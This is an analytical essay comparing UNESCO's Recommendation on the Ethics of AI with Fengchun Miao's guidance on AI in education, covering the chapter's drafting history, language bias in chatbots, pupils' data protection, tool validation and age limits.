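# UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and Fengchun Miao's guidance for education

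## The Recommendation's education chapter and Miao's guidance documents

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding international standard for how governments should handle AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. All 193 did so by acclamation, according to UNESCO (2023). One of its eleven policy chapters covers education and research.

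UNESCO also publishes guidance on AI for ministries, schools, teachers and students. Fengchun Miao, who heads its Unit for Technology and AI in Education in Paris, wrote the main documents with various co-authors. These are *AI and Education: Guidance for Policy-makers* (the policy-makers' guidance), *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (the 2023 guidance) and two competency frameworks from 2024, which set out the AI-related knowledge, values and skills teachers and students should have. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request.

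The dates and authorship of the two sets of documents weaken the case for treating the guidance as the Recommendation applied to schools, although both share the themes of human rights, inclusion, data protection and human oversight.

### What kind of text the Recommendation is

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the printed edition of the adopted text, starts from four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete: proportionality and doing no harm, safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, sustainability, privacy and data protection, human oversight and determination, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, awareness and literacy, and adaptive governance with many stakeholders.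 Human oversight means that people or legal entities stay responsible for what an AI system does, and it includes public as well as individual supervision. Eleven policy areas set tasks for governments in fields that include data policy, gender, labour, health, and education and research (Policy Area 8).

The Recommendation acknowledges in paragraph 11 that its values and principles can conflict in practice, and it leaves such conflicts to case-by-case assessment that respects proportionality and human rights. For example, a ministry that wants detailed data on struggling pupils in order to include them will have to decide for itself how to balance that aim with protecting their privacy.

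The Recommendation addresses member states both as users or developers of AI and as the authorities that make law for it. It also provides "ethical guidance" to everyone else involved in an AI system's life cycle, from programmers to universities to end-users. That includes a school that buys a tutoring program, but member states are responsible for the tasks in the education chapter.

Article IV, paragraph 4 of UNESCO's Constitution distinguishes conventions from recommendations. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, UNESCO's assembly of member states, and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority and states do not ratify it, but they still take on procedural duties. They must submit the text to their competent authorities within a year and, under Article VIII, report on what they did about it.

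In the operative clause, the General Conference recommends that states apply the Recommendation's provisions "on a voluntary basis". Neither of the 2020 drafts included those words. Russia proposed them, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). Several other states thought this was already understood, but the meeting accepted the addition.

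Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation, argued in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that the text would still carry normative weight, as the first authoritative AI-specific instrument that states had negotiated globally. That seems right, within limits. A campaigner can cite the text to a ministry, but the Recommendation gives nobody a right to sue over paragraph 104. Some of its clauses restate binding duties, such as those in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the preamble lists, but those duties would exist without the Recommendation.

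Miao's guidance has less formal authority than the Recommendation. Governments don't vote on it, and it carries UNESCO's usual disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not commit the organisation. But it can be published faster and go into more detail. The General Conference ordered the Recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it two years later. The 2023 guidance appeared that September, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

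### Paragraphs 101 to 111

The education chapter opens by saying that states should provide AI literacy education to the public at all levels (paragraph 101). Under paragraph 102, they should also build the "prerequisite skills" for it, especially in countries and regions where people lack them. These skills include reading, numeracy, coding and media literacy, as well as critical thinking, teamwork and socio-emotional skills. Paragraph 103 adds awareness programmes for technical and non-technical audiences, with human rights and children's rights among the topics.

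Paragraph 104 covers AI as a teaching tool. States should encourage research on its responsible and ethical use in teaching, teacher training and e-learning, and assess its effects on students, teachers and the quality of education. They should also keep in mind the relational and social side of schooling. Strict requirements should apply to systems that monitor learners, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour. AI should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities" and without extracting sensitive information. The paragraph ends by prohibiting the misuse of learners' data, using "must" where the rest of the chapter uses "should".

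Paragraph 105 covers participation and leadership in AI education programmes by girls and women, persons with disabilities, minorities and others who are not fully digitally included. Under paragraph 106, states should develop AI ethics curricula for all levels of education, combine technical teaching with the humanities, and offer online courses in local and indigenous languages.

The last five paragraphs are about research. States should fund or encourage AI research, particularly on AI ethics (107), and train researchers in research ethics (108). They should encourage companies to open data to scientists, especially in poorer countries (109). The Recommendation also calls for independent and interdisciplinary work (110) and for care with conclusions that rest on data-driven methods (111).

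Nearly half of the chapter is science policy, and most of the rest is about teaching people what AI is. Only one of its eleven paragraphs, paragraph 104, deals with pupils using AI systems, and it is in effect the Recommendation's only source of rules on classroom use.

### How paragraph 104 grew

UNESCO's Director-General appointed a group of 24 independent experts in March 2020 to write the first drafts of the Recommendation. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, had no education chapter, and most of its clauses on schooling were under the heading of capacity building for AI ethics. Under paragraph 71, the two-sentence precursor of paragraph 104, states should encourage research on AI in teaching, assess its impact, and make sure that it empowers students and teachers.

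A consultation over the summer drew more than 50,000 comments. By 7 September the experts had given education and research their own policy area. The matching paragraph in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is number 105. The experts had changed "use" to "responsible use" and added a passage on the emotional and social side of teaching and the value of traditional forms of education. The paragraph still did not mention cognitive abilities, learners' data, monitoring learners or predicting their behaviour.

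All of those protections were in the text by 25 June 2021. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which government experts approved that week, contains paragraph 104 in nearly its final wording. The clauses were therefore added in the nine months after the expert group gave its draft to governments.

It is unclear who proposed the new sentences. Forty-eight states and two observers sent written comments on the September draft, and UNESCO's secretariat worked these into the text in January and February 2021. The resulting *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) went to member states in March. Formal sessions followed in April and June, with more than 40 hours of consultations in between on over 300 amendments. The new sentences could have come from either stage. UNESCO's rapporteur mentions paragraph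 104 only once, on another matter. An observer, the International Association of University Professors and Lecturers, wanted states to support teachers directly in using AI as well as encourage research, but the adopted paragraph has no such clause.

Other changes to the chapter in the same months added human rights and children's rights to the awareness programmes in paragraph 103. Indigenous languages were added to paragraph 106 after a debate in which Russia worried that leaving out the term "minority languages" would cut some groups off from AI ethics education. The other delegations took "local languages" to include minority languages.

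Some changes arguably weakened the text. In September 2020 the experts wrote that scientists' access to company data should not come at the expense of privacy. Under the adopted paragraph 109, that access should conform to "relevant privacy and data protection standards", which protects privacy less in a country whose standards are poor. The May 2020 principle on literacy included a line that interaction with AI systems should not disempower children, but the adopted principle has no sentence about children. The wording on cognitive abilities in paragraph 104 restores part of that idea, though only for learners.

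### Who prepared which document

The Recommendation came out of UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector. According to the cover of UNESCO's September 2020 draft, the head of that sector and its bioethics section supported the expert group. The rapporteur credits the same official and her team with supporting the negotiations. The sector's name is also on the printed edition.

Miao works in a different branch, the Education Sector. While the experts were drafting, he was Chief of its Unit for ICT in Education, the title given in *Fengchun Miao*, a short speaker biography from the Council of Europe. No public record seems to show that his unit helped write the education chapter, and UNESCO's rapporteur never mentions the Education Sector. This is weak evidence that the unit was not involved, because sectors of one organisation consult each other without leaving minutes, and it would be odd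 to draft a chapter on education without asking the education staff. Still, anyone who says Miao contributed to the Recommendation would need a source.

WISE's *Fengchun Miao*, a profile from the Qatari education initiative, describes Miao as leading the programmes on generative AI guidance and on the competency frameworks. The University of Jordan's *Keynote Speakers* credits him with overseeing the release of the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education, the 2019 declaration that began the series.

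He appears to still hold the post. The University of Hong Kong's *AI Competencies for Schools and Higher Education Institutions* (2026) lists him as Chief of the Unit for Technology and AI in Education for a keynote on 15 May 2026. MENA HELF's *Dr. Fengchun Miao*, a speaker page for a Dubai conference in late September 2026, gives him the same title. Organisers reuse old biographies, so the May date is firmer.

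### Does the guidance implement the Recommendation?

Writers cite UNESCO's guidance for policy-makers, *AI and education*, as published in either 2021 or 2022. Its imprint reads "Published in 2021", and it came out before the General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November of that year.

| Date | Document | Prepared by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Beijing Consensus | Participants in a UNESCO conference in Beijing | Conference declaration |
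| 2021 | Policy-makers' guidance | Miao, Holmes, Huang and Zhang | Authors' publication |
| November 2021 | The Recommendation | Expert group, Social and Human Sciences Sector, member states | Standard adopted by states, voluntary |
| September 2023 | 2023 guidance | Miao and Holmes | Authors' publication |
| 2024 | Competency framework for teachers | Miao and Cukurova | Authors' publication |
| 2024 | Competency framework for students | Miao, Shiohira and Lao | Authors' publication |

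The Beijing Consensus is a list of recommendations to governments, international organisations and UNESCO itself. According to ProFuturo's summary, *The Beijing Consensus*, the first advice to governments is to plan strategies for AI in education that cover the whole system, fit existing education policy and are funded. UNESCO presented the policy-makers' guidance, which came out before the Recommendation was adopted, as part of implementing the Consensus.

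In section 3.1 of the 2023 guidance, Miao and Holmes present the documents in a different order, starting with the Recommendation. They call it the normative framework for dealing with the controversies around generative AI, including those in education and research. They say it is based on a human-centred approach, UNESCO's term for using AI to develop human capabilities, guided by human rights. They then describe the Beijing Consensus as elaborating what this approach implies for education, and the policy-makers' guidance as refining it further.

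This reverses the order of events. The Beijing Consensus dates from May 2019, and the experts did not begin drafting the Recommendation until March 2020. Nor did the drafters present the Recommendation as a successor to the Consensus. The preamble lists more than twenty treaties, declarations and resolutions, but neither it nor the annex to which the negotiators moved their list of other AI frameworks mentions the Consensus. The label "human-centred" also fits the Recommendation only loosely. The phrase does not occur in its preamble, its values and principles or its education chapter, whereas the participants in Beijing had already called for AI that is centred on people. Miao and Holmes seem to have interpreted the Recommendation using the vocabulary of their own sector.

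Section 3.1 may instead rank the texts by authority and scope, with the general standard that states adopted at the top and the more specific education texts below it. Read this way, the passage is a reasonable account of how their contents fit together, since the Consensus does provide detail on schools that the Recommendation lacks, regardless of which came first.

The 2023 guidance and the competency frameworks are better described as interpreting the Recommendation for schools than as implementing it. They use ideas that Miao's unit had been working on since 2019. The Recommendation leaves implementation to states, and publications that do not commit UNESCO can only advise them. The policy-makers' guidance came out before the Recommendation, so it could not have implemented it.

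### How states account for what they do

Paragraph 131 leaves monitoring to states, "according to their specific conditions", while UNESCO supplies the methods. The main ones are a readiness assessment of how prepared a country is and an ethical impact assessment for particular AI systems. Russia objected even to this limited role, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that both tools should be available only on request. Other delegations answered that the text already limited UNESCO to working with "interested Member States".

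When the Recommendation passed, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, promised that the organisation would ask states "to report regularly on their progress and practices". Beijing Normal University reprinted her statement in *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议* (2021). There seems to be no public synthesis yet of what states have reported about the education chapter.

The readiness assessments are the nearest substitute. In a November contribution to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) reported that over 70 countries were carrying one out. One of the assessments' five dimensions is scientific and educational, and its findings concern skills. In South Africa, only 15% of the population had basic computing skills and 5% had advanced ones, compared with global averages of roughly 44% and 7.5%. In Senegal, women made up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering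 and mathematics. UNESCO advised investing in talent and expanding national education and retraining.

These figures are relevant to paragraphs 101, 102 and 105, but not to paragraph 104. The indicators UNESCO names for this dimension are research spending, research output and AI talent. None would show whether schools restrict the monitoring of pupils or whether a tutoring system weakens pupils' thinking. The audience was a science commission, which may partly explain this emphasis. The assessments also describe where a country stands, so a low skills figure cannot show whether the Recommendation changed what the government did.

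Other figures measure activity. In a review of its work in 2024, UNESCO reported that it had helped 60 member states bring the Recommendation's principles into law and policy, a total that covers all fields, not just education. Miao (2026), in *Human-centred AI competency development*, lists regional seminars between April 2024 and December 2025 for the Arab States, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia. The closest thing to an institutional result comes from EdCentral's *UNESCO survey*, in which nearly two-thirds of the responding higher education institutions have guidance on AI use or are developing it. All the respondents host a UNESCO Chair or belong to UNESCO's university network, so they are among the institutions most likely to have followed its advice. Many also had their own reasons to write rules once their students had chatbots.

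## Human rights and inclusion

In UNESCO's Recommendation, human rights are entitlements that people already hold under international law, and everyone involved with an AI system must respect them. Paragraph 13 bases these rights on the equal worth of each person, whatever their language, ethnic origin or disability. Paragraph 14 extends the protection to communities, which AI should not subordinate economically, culturally or mentally. People may define a good quality of life for themselves, as long as their definition violates nobody's rights. Paragraph 15 rules out treating people as objects when AI systems assist them, and mentions children in particular. Paragraph 16 requires companies, engineers and academics, as well as governments, to respect human rights.

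In the Recommendation, inclusion covers access, participation and representation. Access includes an internet connection, its quality and the skills to use it (paragraph 30). Under paragraph 21, nobody should take advantage of a country's poor infrastructure or weak laws. Paragraph 19 covers active participation by people of any background. Representation gets the least attention in these paragraphs. Paragraph 28 mentions "locally relevant content" and paragraph 29 deals with biased results, but the demand that training data reflect a country's population appears only in paragraph 67. Paragraph 20 protects the "optional use" of AI, so inclusion does not require everyone to use it.

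### From AI lessons to AI tools

The education chapter applies these ideas mainly to teaching people about AI. The literacy lessons in paragraph 101 are partly meant to reduce inequalities that the spread of AI creates. States should also monitor how much under-represented groups take part in AI education (105) and offer the local-language ethics courses in formats that disabled people can use (106). A state could do all of this while its schools bought tutoring software that worked in only one language.

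Miao and Holmes close much of that gap in section 4.1 of the 2023 guidance, which is about the tools. They advise governments to find out who lacks or cannot afford internet access and to work towards universal connectivity. They also recommend lasting funding for AI tools for learners with disabilities or special needs. Both measures are expensive. About 2.6 billion people, nearly a third of humanity, were offline in 2024, according to a UNESCO report summarised in the World Digital Education Alliance's *Digital Education Bulletin*.

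The other measures concern the AI systems themselves. Governments should develop criteria to ensure that generative AI systems contain no gender bias, hate speech or discrimination against marginalised groups. This is stricter than paragraph 29, under which developers and users should make "all reasonable efforts" to minimise bias, and probably no supplier could prove it had met the stricter standard. Governments should also require suppliers to train their models on data in several languages, especially local and indigenous ones, and to stop their systems from promoting dominant languages or cultural norms.

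### Do models repeat the dominant view?

Section 2.7 gives the argument for the language requirements. A generative model learns which words tend to follow which in its training text. Mainstream opinions appear there often, so the model is likely to repeat them. Communities with little presence online supply little text, so their views rarely appear in the output. Miao and Holmes conclude that teachers and pupils should treat any output as the dominant view of the world when the training data was produced.

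Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied the output is. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different request templates. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated a diversity score:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. If a model makes two claims equally often, it scores 2. If it makes one of them nine times out of ten, it scores about 1.4.

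Scores rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except the Chinese family Qwen. Still, the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while up to 40 Google results per topic averaged 3,110, and the method understates the gap. Letting models consult web pages before answering raised their scores considerably, especially on topics where the pages themselves were more varied. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, so buying a larger model may not help.

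For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The models represented English-language knowledge better for five countries and local-language knowledge better for none. All eight local languages have active Wikipedias, and the requests were in English. The study did not include a minority language, which could well fare worse.

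Section 2.7 is therefore right about the direction of the problem but overstates its extent. Frequency in the training data is only part of the cause. After the initial training, developers adjust a model using example answers and human ratings, which can narrow its output further. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with an imagined survey in which 55% of people prefer one policy but the model chooses it 99% of the time. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters contribute to this because they tend to prefer typical answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. The paper's own experiments show that narrowing is avoidable, because further training on examples can also bring variety closer to the desired level, depending on the model and the data.

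Training a model to fit a national culture can leave minorities worse off. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), researchers tuned models on survey answers about values. After tuning, Gemma-2-9B gave 1.07 different answers per question, down from about 2.5, compared with 3.6 among people. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the tuned models always chose "do not trust very much".

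Adding minority-language text, as section 4.1 requires, makes such text less rare in the training data but doesn't address what happens in later training. A ministry would do better to test the finished product's output.

### A chatbot for a minority-language school

Suppose a primary school teaches in a minority language, and a foreign company offers it a chatbot trained mostly on English. The two texts recommend the following.

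| | The Recommendation | The 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Promote access to AI with locally relevant content (28); make developers disclose and combat stereotyping, with attention to regions where data are scarce (66); examine whether language tools reduce the use of endangered languages (95) | Set language requirements for suppliers and criteria for detecting bias |
| Supplier | Make reasonable efforts to avoid biased results (29); keep to its home country's ethical standards abroad (120) | Train on local and indigenous languages; stop the system from favouring dominant ones |
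| School | Use AI only where it suits the aim and the context (26) | Protect linguistic diversity when using the tool; make sure teachers and pupils question its output |

Neither text sets a standard for how well the chatbot must work in the pupils' language. A supplier could satisfy the wording of section 4.1 by adding a small collection of texts and still sell a product that often makes mistakes in that language.

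They also leave open what to do if no supplier offers anything better. If the school refuses the chatbot, its pupils miss out on a tool that other pupils have, which conflicts with paragraph 28. If it accepts, children may start doing their homework in English, the kind of decline paragraph 95 warns about. Paragraph 94 encourages states to use AI to preserve endangered languages. Limiting the chatbot to English lessons until it passes a test in the pupils' own language seems the most defensible course, but the ministry and the school would have to decide that themselves.

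Training text in a small language may consist largely of recorded stories, school materials and radio broadcasts. Paragraph 47 includes respect for Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data, so an Indigenous community could refuse to share this material. Other linguistic minorities have no equivalent clause, and the requirement in section 4.1 gives suppliers a reason to collect as much as they can.

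### Binding a foreign supplier

All of this assumes that the ministry can make the supplier comply. There seems to be no published critique devoted to whether poorer states can do this, but the Recommendation gives grounds for doubt. Paragraph 42 refers to companies within a state's "effective territory and control", and a company with no office in the country may be outside both. According to paragraph 120, poorer countries are more exposed to abuses of market dominance, partly because they lack regulations and trained people. Its remedy is for exporters to follow their home countries' ethical standards. That could help with privacy, but those standards are unlikely to cover a minority language spoken on another continent.

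A ministry can set terms for an AI company as a buyer, even where it could never enforce a law against the company. The FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation with ties to investors, recommends regulating procurement and vendor contracts as "primary governance instruments" for AI in schools. A contract can require tests in the local language and let the ministry withhold payment if the product fails them. But a small order gives a ministry little bargaining power, and pupils can use free chatbots that no contract covers. States that share a minority language could gain bargaining power by buying together, as Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador might for Quechua.

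The state can also run the platform itself. UNESCO, the UN children's fund UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union launched the Charter for Public Digital Learning Platforms in Helsinki on 13 March 2026. Its seven principles are that platforms should be public, inclusive, pedagogical, complementary to schools, open, focused and trustworthy (UNICEF, 2026). An inclusive platform should be available in several languages, accessible to learners with disabilities, and designed for cheap devices with limited connectivity. "Public" means that public authorities govern, finance and control the platform, and that the country keeps sovereignty over its data.

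The Charter has much the same aims as section 4.1, but it makes language support part of a public service instead of a demand on a company. The launch statement does not mention Miao. UNICEF warned at the launch that education funding faced a US$3.2 billion decline by 2026, which could make it harder for public authorities to finance a platform. A state platform could still run on a foreign company's model, and the ministry would then have to negotiate a contract with that company.

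### Colonization and sovereignty

In the Hong Kong keynote of May 2026, Miao used sharper language than either text. The slides include the phrase "AI-driven colonization" and describe AI in infrastructure as "a divisive intellectual infrastructure", with an arrow pointing to "Reclaiming intellectual sovereignty". They contain no explicit argument. A later, more practical slide lists criteria for checking AI tools, including how well the training data represent the languages and cultures of the intended users.

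The Recommendation supports the worry behind these phrases. Paragraph 14 opposes the cultural and mental subordination of communities. Paragraph 3 warns that AI could concentrate cultural content, data and income "in the hands of only a few actors", and the preamble says that poorer countries have been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics.

The Recommendation gives much less support to the diagnosis. It does not describe the AI market as colonial, and it responds to inequality by calling for cooperation. Under paragraph 28, the most technologically advanced countries have a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced. The sovereignty in paragraph 46 is a state's power to regulate data within its territory, subject to international law. "Intellectual sovereignty" is broader. It fits well with paragraph 14 if it belongs to learners and communities, but if it belongs to governments,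 they could use it to justify restricting what pupils read, although under paragraph 113 states should ensure that people have access to a diversity of viewpoints online.

### Critics of UNESCO's framing

In a lecture at the University of Hong Kong's Comparative Education Research Centre, the education scholar Yoko Mochizuki argued that UNESCO warns against unethical AI yet presents the technology as beneficial and inevitable for education, which closes off other futures. UNESCO's documents also rely heavily on Anglo-American academics and researchers in private companies. Mochizuki pointed to posthumanist thinkers, who do not put humans at the centre of ethics, as alternatives. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) summarises a paper with a related criticism, that there is a "structural decoupling" between UNESCO's commitments to rights and its work on AI in education.

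The criticism that AI is treated as inevitable is weaker against the Recommendation, which is meant to give societies a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies" (paragraph 1). Miao's 2026 slides also advise governments to weigh AI against other priorities before promoting it to teachers. The criticism about sources is harder to answer. Although states from every region negotiated the Recommendation, a few authors chose what to cite in the guidance.

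Influence also comes from outside the West. At the lecture, Mark Bray wanted more attention to China's role, and Edward Vickers agreed, arguing that the finances and geopolitics behind the debate are more complicated than the decolonial critique suggests. *UNESCO, the Geopolitics of AI, and China's Engagement* (Mochizuki and Vickers, 2024) describes how China has used UNESCO to promote its national brand in education, especially in science and AI.

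In 2025, UNESCO published *AI and the future of education*, an anthology of 21 essays that also draws on non-Western and posthumanist philosophy, although its introduction still puts human rights at the core.

The best defence of universal rights is that minorities need them against their own governments. Under paragraph 65, states should take local customs and religious traditions into full consideration, but human rights take precedence. A ministry that wants a single national language in its schools may see this as an outside imposition, but it gives a minority-language school a standard that the ministry cannot rewrite alone. National control of platforms and data offers no such protection, because the ministry could use that control to leave the minority language out.

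## Data protection and the checking of AI tools

A ministry that controls a learning platform also controls the records of pupils' answers, mistakes, messages and hours of use. UNESCO's Recommendation treats privacy as a right essential to human dignity, autonomy and agency (paragraph 32). Under paragraph 33, anyone who processes personal data needs a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis, such as informed consent. Paragraph 34 adds privacy impact assessments, which should also cover social and ethical effects, and privacy by design, which means building protection into a system from the start.

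The Recommendation's chapter on data policy states that people should be able to see and erase their personal data in AI systems, with some exceptions and under independent oversight (73). Its examples of sensitive data include health, biometric and criminal records, but also gender, age, language and social origin (74), several of which appear in an ordinary school register.

This breadth causes a problem in paragraph 104, which says AI should support learning "without extracting sensitive information". Taken literally, this would prevent a reading program from asking for a child's age or home language. It would also prevent a ministry from checking whether the program treats girls or minority pupils unfairly, because the ministry would need to know which pupils belong to those groups. The same sentence also requires compliance with "relevant personal data protection standards", so the sensible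 reading is that schools may collect what the law allows for a stated educational purpose. That reading has the same weakness as paragraph 109, because the protection is only as strong as the country's standards.

The ban on misusing learners' data is also narrower than it looks, because it covers only "misuse, misappropriation or criminal exploitation, including for commercial purposes". A supplier that improves its product with pupils' answers could argue that this is commercial use but not misuse. Paragraph 73 gives that argument some support, since it is written on the assumption that companies will use personal data commercially and calls for an appropriate level of protection when they do. A school that wants to ban all commercial use of its learners' data would need to do so in the contract.

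Paragraph 104 also does not specify its strict requirements for monitoring, assessment and prediction. UNESCO's guidance for policy-makers describes practices that these requirements would have to cover. Some schools had installed cameras above the blackboard that sorted pupils' faces into seven emotional states and notified the teacher when a child seemed distracted. The cameras made pupils more anxious and changed how they behaved. Other schools used headbands that measured brain activity, although neuroscientists doubted the makers' claims about learning.

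### Duties for four groups

Miao and Holmes make the general rule more concrete in the 2023 guidance by dividing responsibility for generative AI among governments, suppliers, institutions and individual users. Governments should coordinate ministries, align their laws, classify AI systems by risk, legislate on personal data, set an age limit and protect national data ownership. The guidance lists ten categories of accountability for suppliers.

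| Category | What the supplier should do |
|---|---|
| Human accountability | Answer for keeping to ethical values and lawful purposes |
| Trustworthy data and models | Use lawful sources, and personal data only with consent |
| Non-discriminatory content | Prevent biased or hateful output |
| Explainability and transparency | Explain data sources and methods to public agencies |
| Labelling | Mark AI-generated content as such |
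| Security and safety | Keep the service secure throughout its life |
| Appropriate access and use | State the intended users and purposes |
| Limitations and predictable risks | Disclose limits and prevent foreseeable harm |
| Complaints and remedies | Give users a way to complain and respond to them |
| Unlawful use | Monitor it and report it to the authorities |

None of the ten headings specifically covers the records a pupil creates while using a tool. Governments are responsible for protecting those records and should legislate against unlawful storage, profiling and sharing. A supplier in a country without a privacy law could therefore address all ten headings and still have no fixed date for deleting a child's conversations.

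Institutions should audit the algorithms, data and outputs of the tools they use, check that the use is proportionate, watch for long-term effects and make sure the tools suit the pupils' ages. Individual users should read the terms of use, act ethically and report illegal applications. Much of this is unrealistic for a village primary school. It cannot audit a model that a foreign company keeps secret, and its pupils are unlikely to read the terms. A national or regional body would have to do the technical work once, for all schools.

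The guidance also lists seven steps for regulators, though it introduces them as six. Governments should adopt a general data protection law, fund an AI strategy across all ministries, make specific rules on AI ethics, adapt copyright law, write a framework for generative AI, build people's capacity to use it, and reflect on its long-term implications. The count may differ because the seventh is hardly a regulatory step.

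The figures for these steps are now out of date. In 2023, Miao and Holmes reported that 137 of 194 countries had data protection and privacy legislation, and that only China had official rules specifically for generative AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals counted 144 countries with national privacy laws in January 2025. The EU and South Korea have since passed AI laws that also cover generative models.

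Such totals depend heavily on what counts as a law. In 2021 the policy-makers' guidance put the share of countries outside Europe with comprehensive data protection laws below 30%. Even if all of Europe's 45 or so countries were among the 137 counted two years later, over 60% of the remaining countries would have had a law. Legislatures don't pass laws that fast, so most of the increase must come from a looser definition. Neither figure shows whether anyone enforces the law in schools.

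### Checking a tool before adopting it

Validation means checking an AI tool for ethical and educational fitness before a school or ministry adopts it. It is based on paragraph 57 of the Recommendation, under which public authorities should ask whether using AI is appropriate at all, then which method suits the purpose, and then whether adoption would violate the state's human rights obligations. If it would, they should prohibit the use. Paragraph 53 adds external review, and paragraph 51 calls for testing systems before release if they may put human rights at risk.

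Paragraph 62 of the Recommendation asks states to have oversight bodies monitor the AI they buy for areas that are sensitive for human rights, such as law enforcement, welfare, employment, the media, health care and the courts. Listing education too would have helped. The words "such as" leave room for schools, but a ministry that wants to avoid the expense of monitoring can point out that education isn't listed.

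Miao and Holmes divide validation into an ethical and an educational part. Institutions should put a tool through strict ethical checks before they officially adopt it. Before large-scale use, they should also make sure that it causes no predictable harm, teaches effectively, suits the learners' ages and abilities, and fits sound teaching principles. The educational part matters because companies have tended to sell tools before there was good evidence that they work. The 2021 guidance for policy-makers reported more than 60 commercial tutoring systems that adapt to each pupil, but little robust evidence that they worked as well as their developers claimed.

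Miao's 2026 slides offer a longer checklist that includes security, bias, accuracy, explainability, responsibility for data privacy, legal ownership of data and the effect on teachers' rights. The most useful addition may be the supplier's intended business model. A free chatbot has to be paid for somehow, and a ministry should learn more about what will probably happen to pupils' data by asking how than by reading a privacy policy. The slides also mention PolarisEDU, a Beijing sandbox (a controlled test environment) for educational language models, and an accompanying technical standard. A shared facility like this could spare individual schools the work of testing models themselves.

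A single check at purchase isn't enough, because a supplier can replace the model behind a product at any time. Paragraph 56 suggests certification with regular monitoring and, where necessary, recertification. For a chatbot, a ministry could require the supplier to announce each change of model and repeat the tests before the new version reaches pupils.

### Consent and ownership

Informed consent is a weak foundation for data collection in schools. As the policy-makers' guidance acknowledges, many children and some students with learning difficulties cannot give it, for developmental or legal reasons. The usual answer is to ask the parents. In October 2019, new rules in China required parental consent for AI in schools and encryption of all the data. The rules halted the use of facial recognition and brain-sensing headbands, though possibly only temporarily.

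Parental consent is also flawed, because parents can't freely refuse a tool that the whole class uses for homework. The Recommendation addresses the same problem in medicine in paragraph 123, under which patients should give informed consent to the analysis of their data "without preventing access to health care". The education chapter has no clause guaranteeing that a child whose parents refuse still gets the lesson.

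It would be better for schools to rely on consent only for optional extras. For ordinary teaching, a law could define which data a school may process and for what purpose, and the school would then have to explain this to pupils and parents rather than ask them to sign a form. This is consistent with EU data protection law, which treats consent as doubtful when a public authority has power over the people it asks.

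Miao and Holmes also want governments to protect national data ownership, so that large technology companies don't take citizens' data out of the country and keep all the benefit. A state's power to regulate data under paragraph 46 is different from owning them, and paragraph 73 is meant to keep individuals in control of their data. A law that keeps pupils' data on domestic servers may help the state bargain with a foreign supplier, but it doesn't protect a pupil whose own ministry sells the data or keeps them for decades. One of Miao's slides on China lists data infrastructure for using data as "production elements" alongside the country's data security and personal information laws. Paragraph 104 doesn't settle whether pupils' data should be an economic resource.

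### Thirteen or sixteen

The Recommendation's education chapter sets no age limit for using AI. Elsewhere, the Recommendation calls for particular attention to chatbots and companion robots for children (paragraph 125) and for study of what happens when people, especially children, treat AI as human (paragraph 128), but neither paragraph mentions an age.

Miao and Holmes ask countries to debate the right age for independent conversations with generative AI platforms, and say the minimum should be 13. They also report that many commentators find 13 too young and want the law to require 16. They say suppliers should be accountable for verifying age, and parents for monitoring the conversations of underage children.

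The guidance's age limit applies only to children using AI on their own, but the word "independent" is easy to overlook. Media and Learning's *UNESCO urges swift regulation of generative AI in schools* describes a "classroom age limit of 13", which is a much broader rule. Under the guidance's own wording, a teacher could still show a class of nine-year-olds how a chatbot gets a sum wrong.

The argument for an age limit is that developers built most of these tools for adults, and young children struggle to recognise manipulation or unsuitable content. A fixed age is also easy for parents to apply. The argument for setting the limit at 13 is much weaker. As Miao and Holmes explain, that age comes from a 1998 American privacy law, which restricts companies from collecting data on younger children without parental permission. The law was written for websites, decades before today's chatbots,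 so it is not evidence of when a child can handle a persuasive chatbot.

The age limit of 16, like that of 13, comes from data law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets 16 as the default age at which a child can consent to data processing by online services in general, and lets member states lower it to 13. Miao and Holmes describe it more narrowly, as the EU's age for using social media without parental permission. A higher limit would cover more children at risk, but it would also push more teenagers towards unsupervised use at home, where those with the least help from adults would probably fare worst.

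Either age limit is hard to enforce because children can type in a false date of birth. Stronger checks may require an identity document or a face scan, which means the supplier has to collect sensitive data about every user to protect the youngest.

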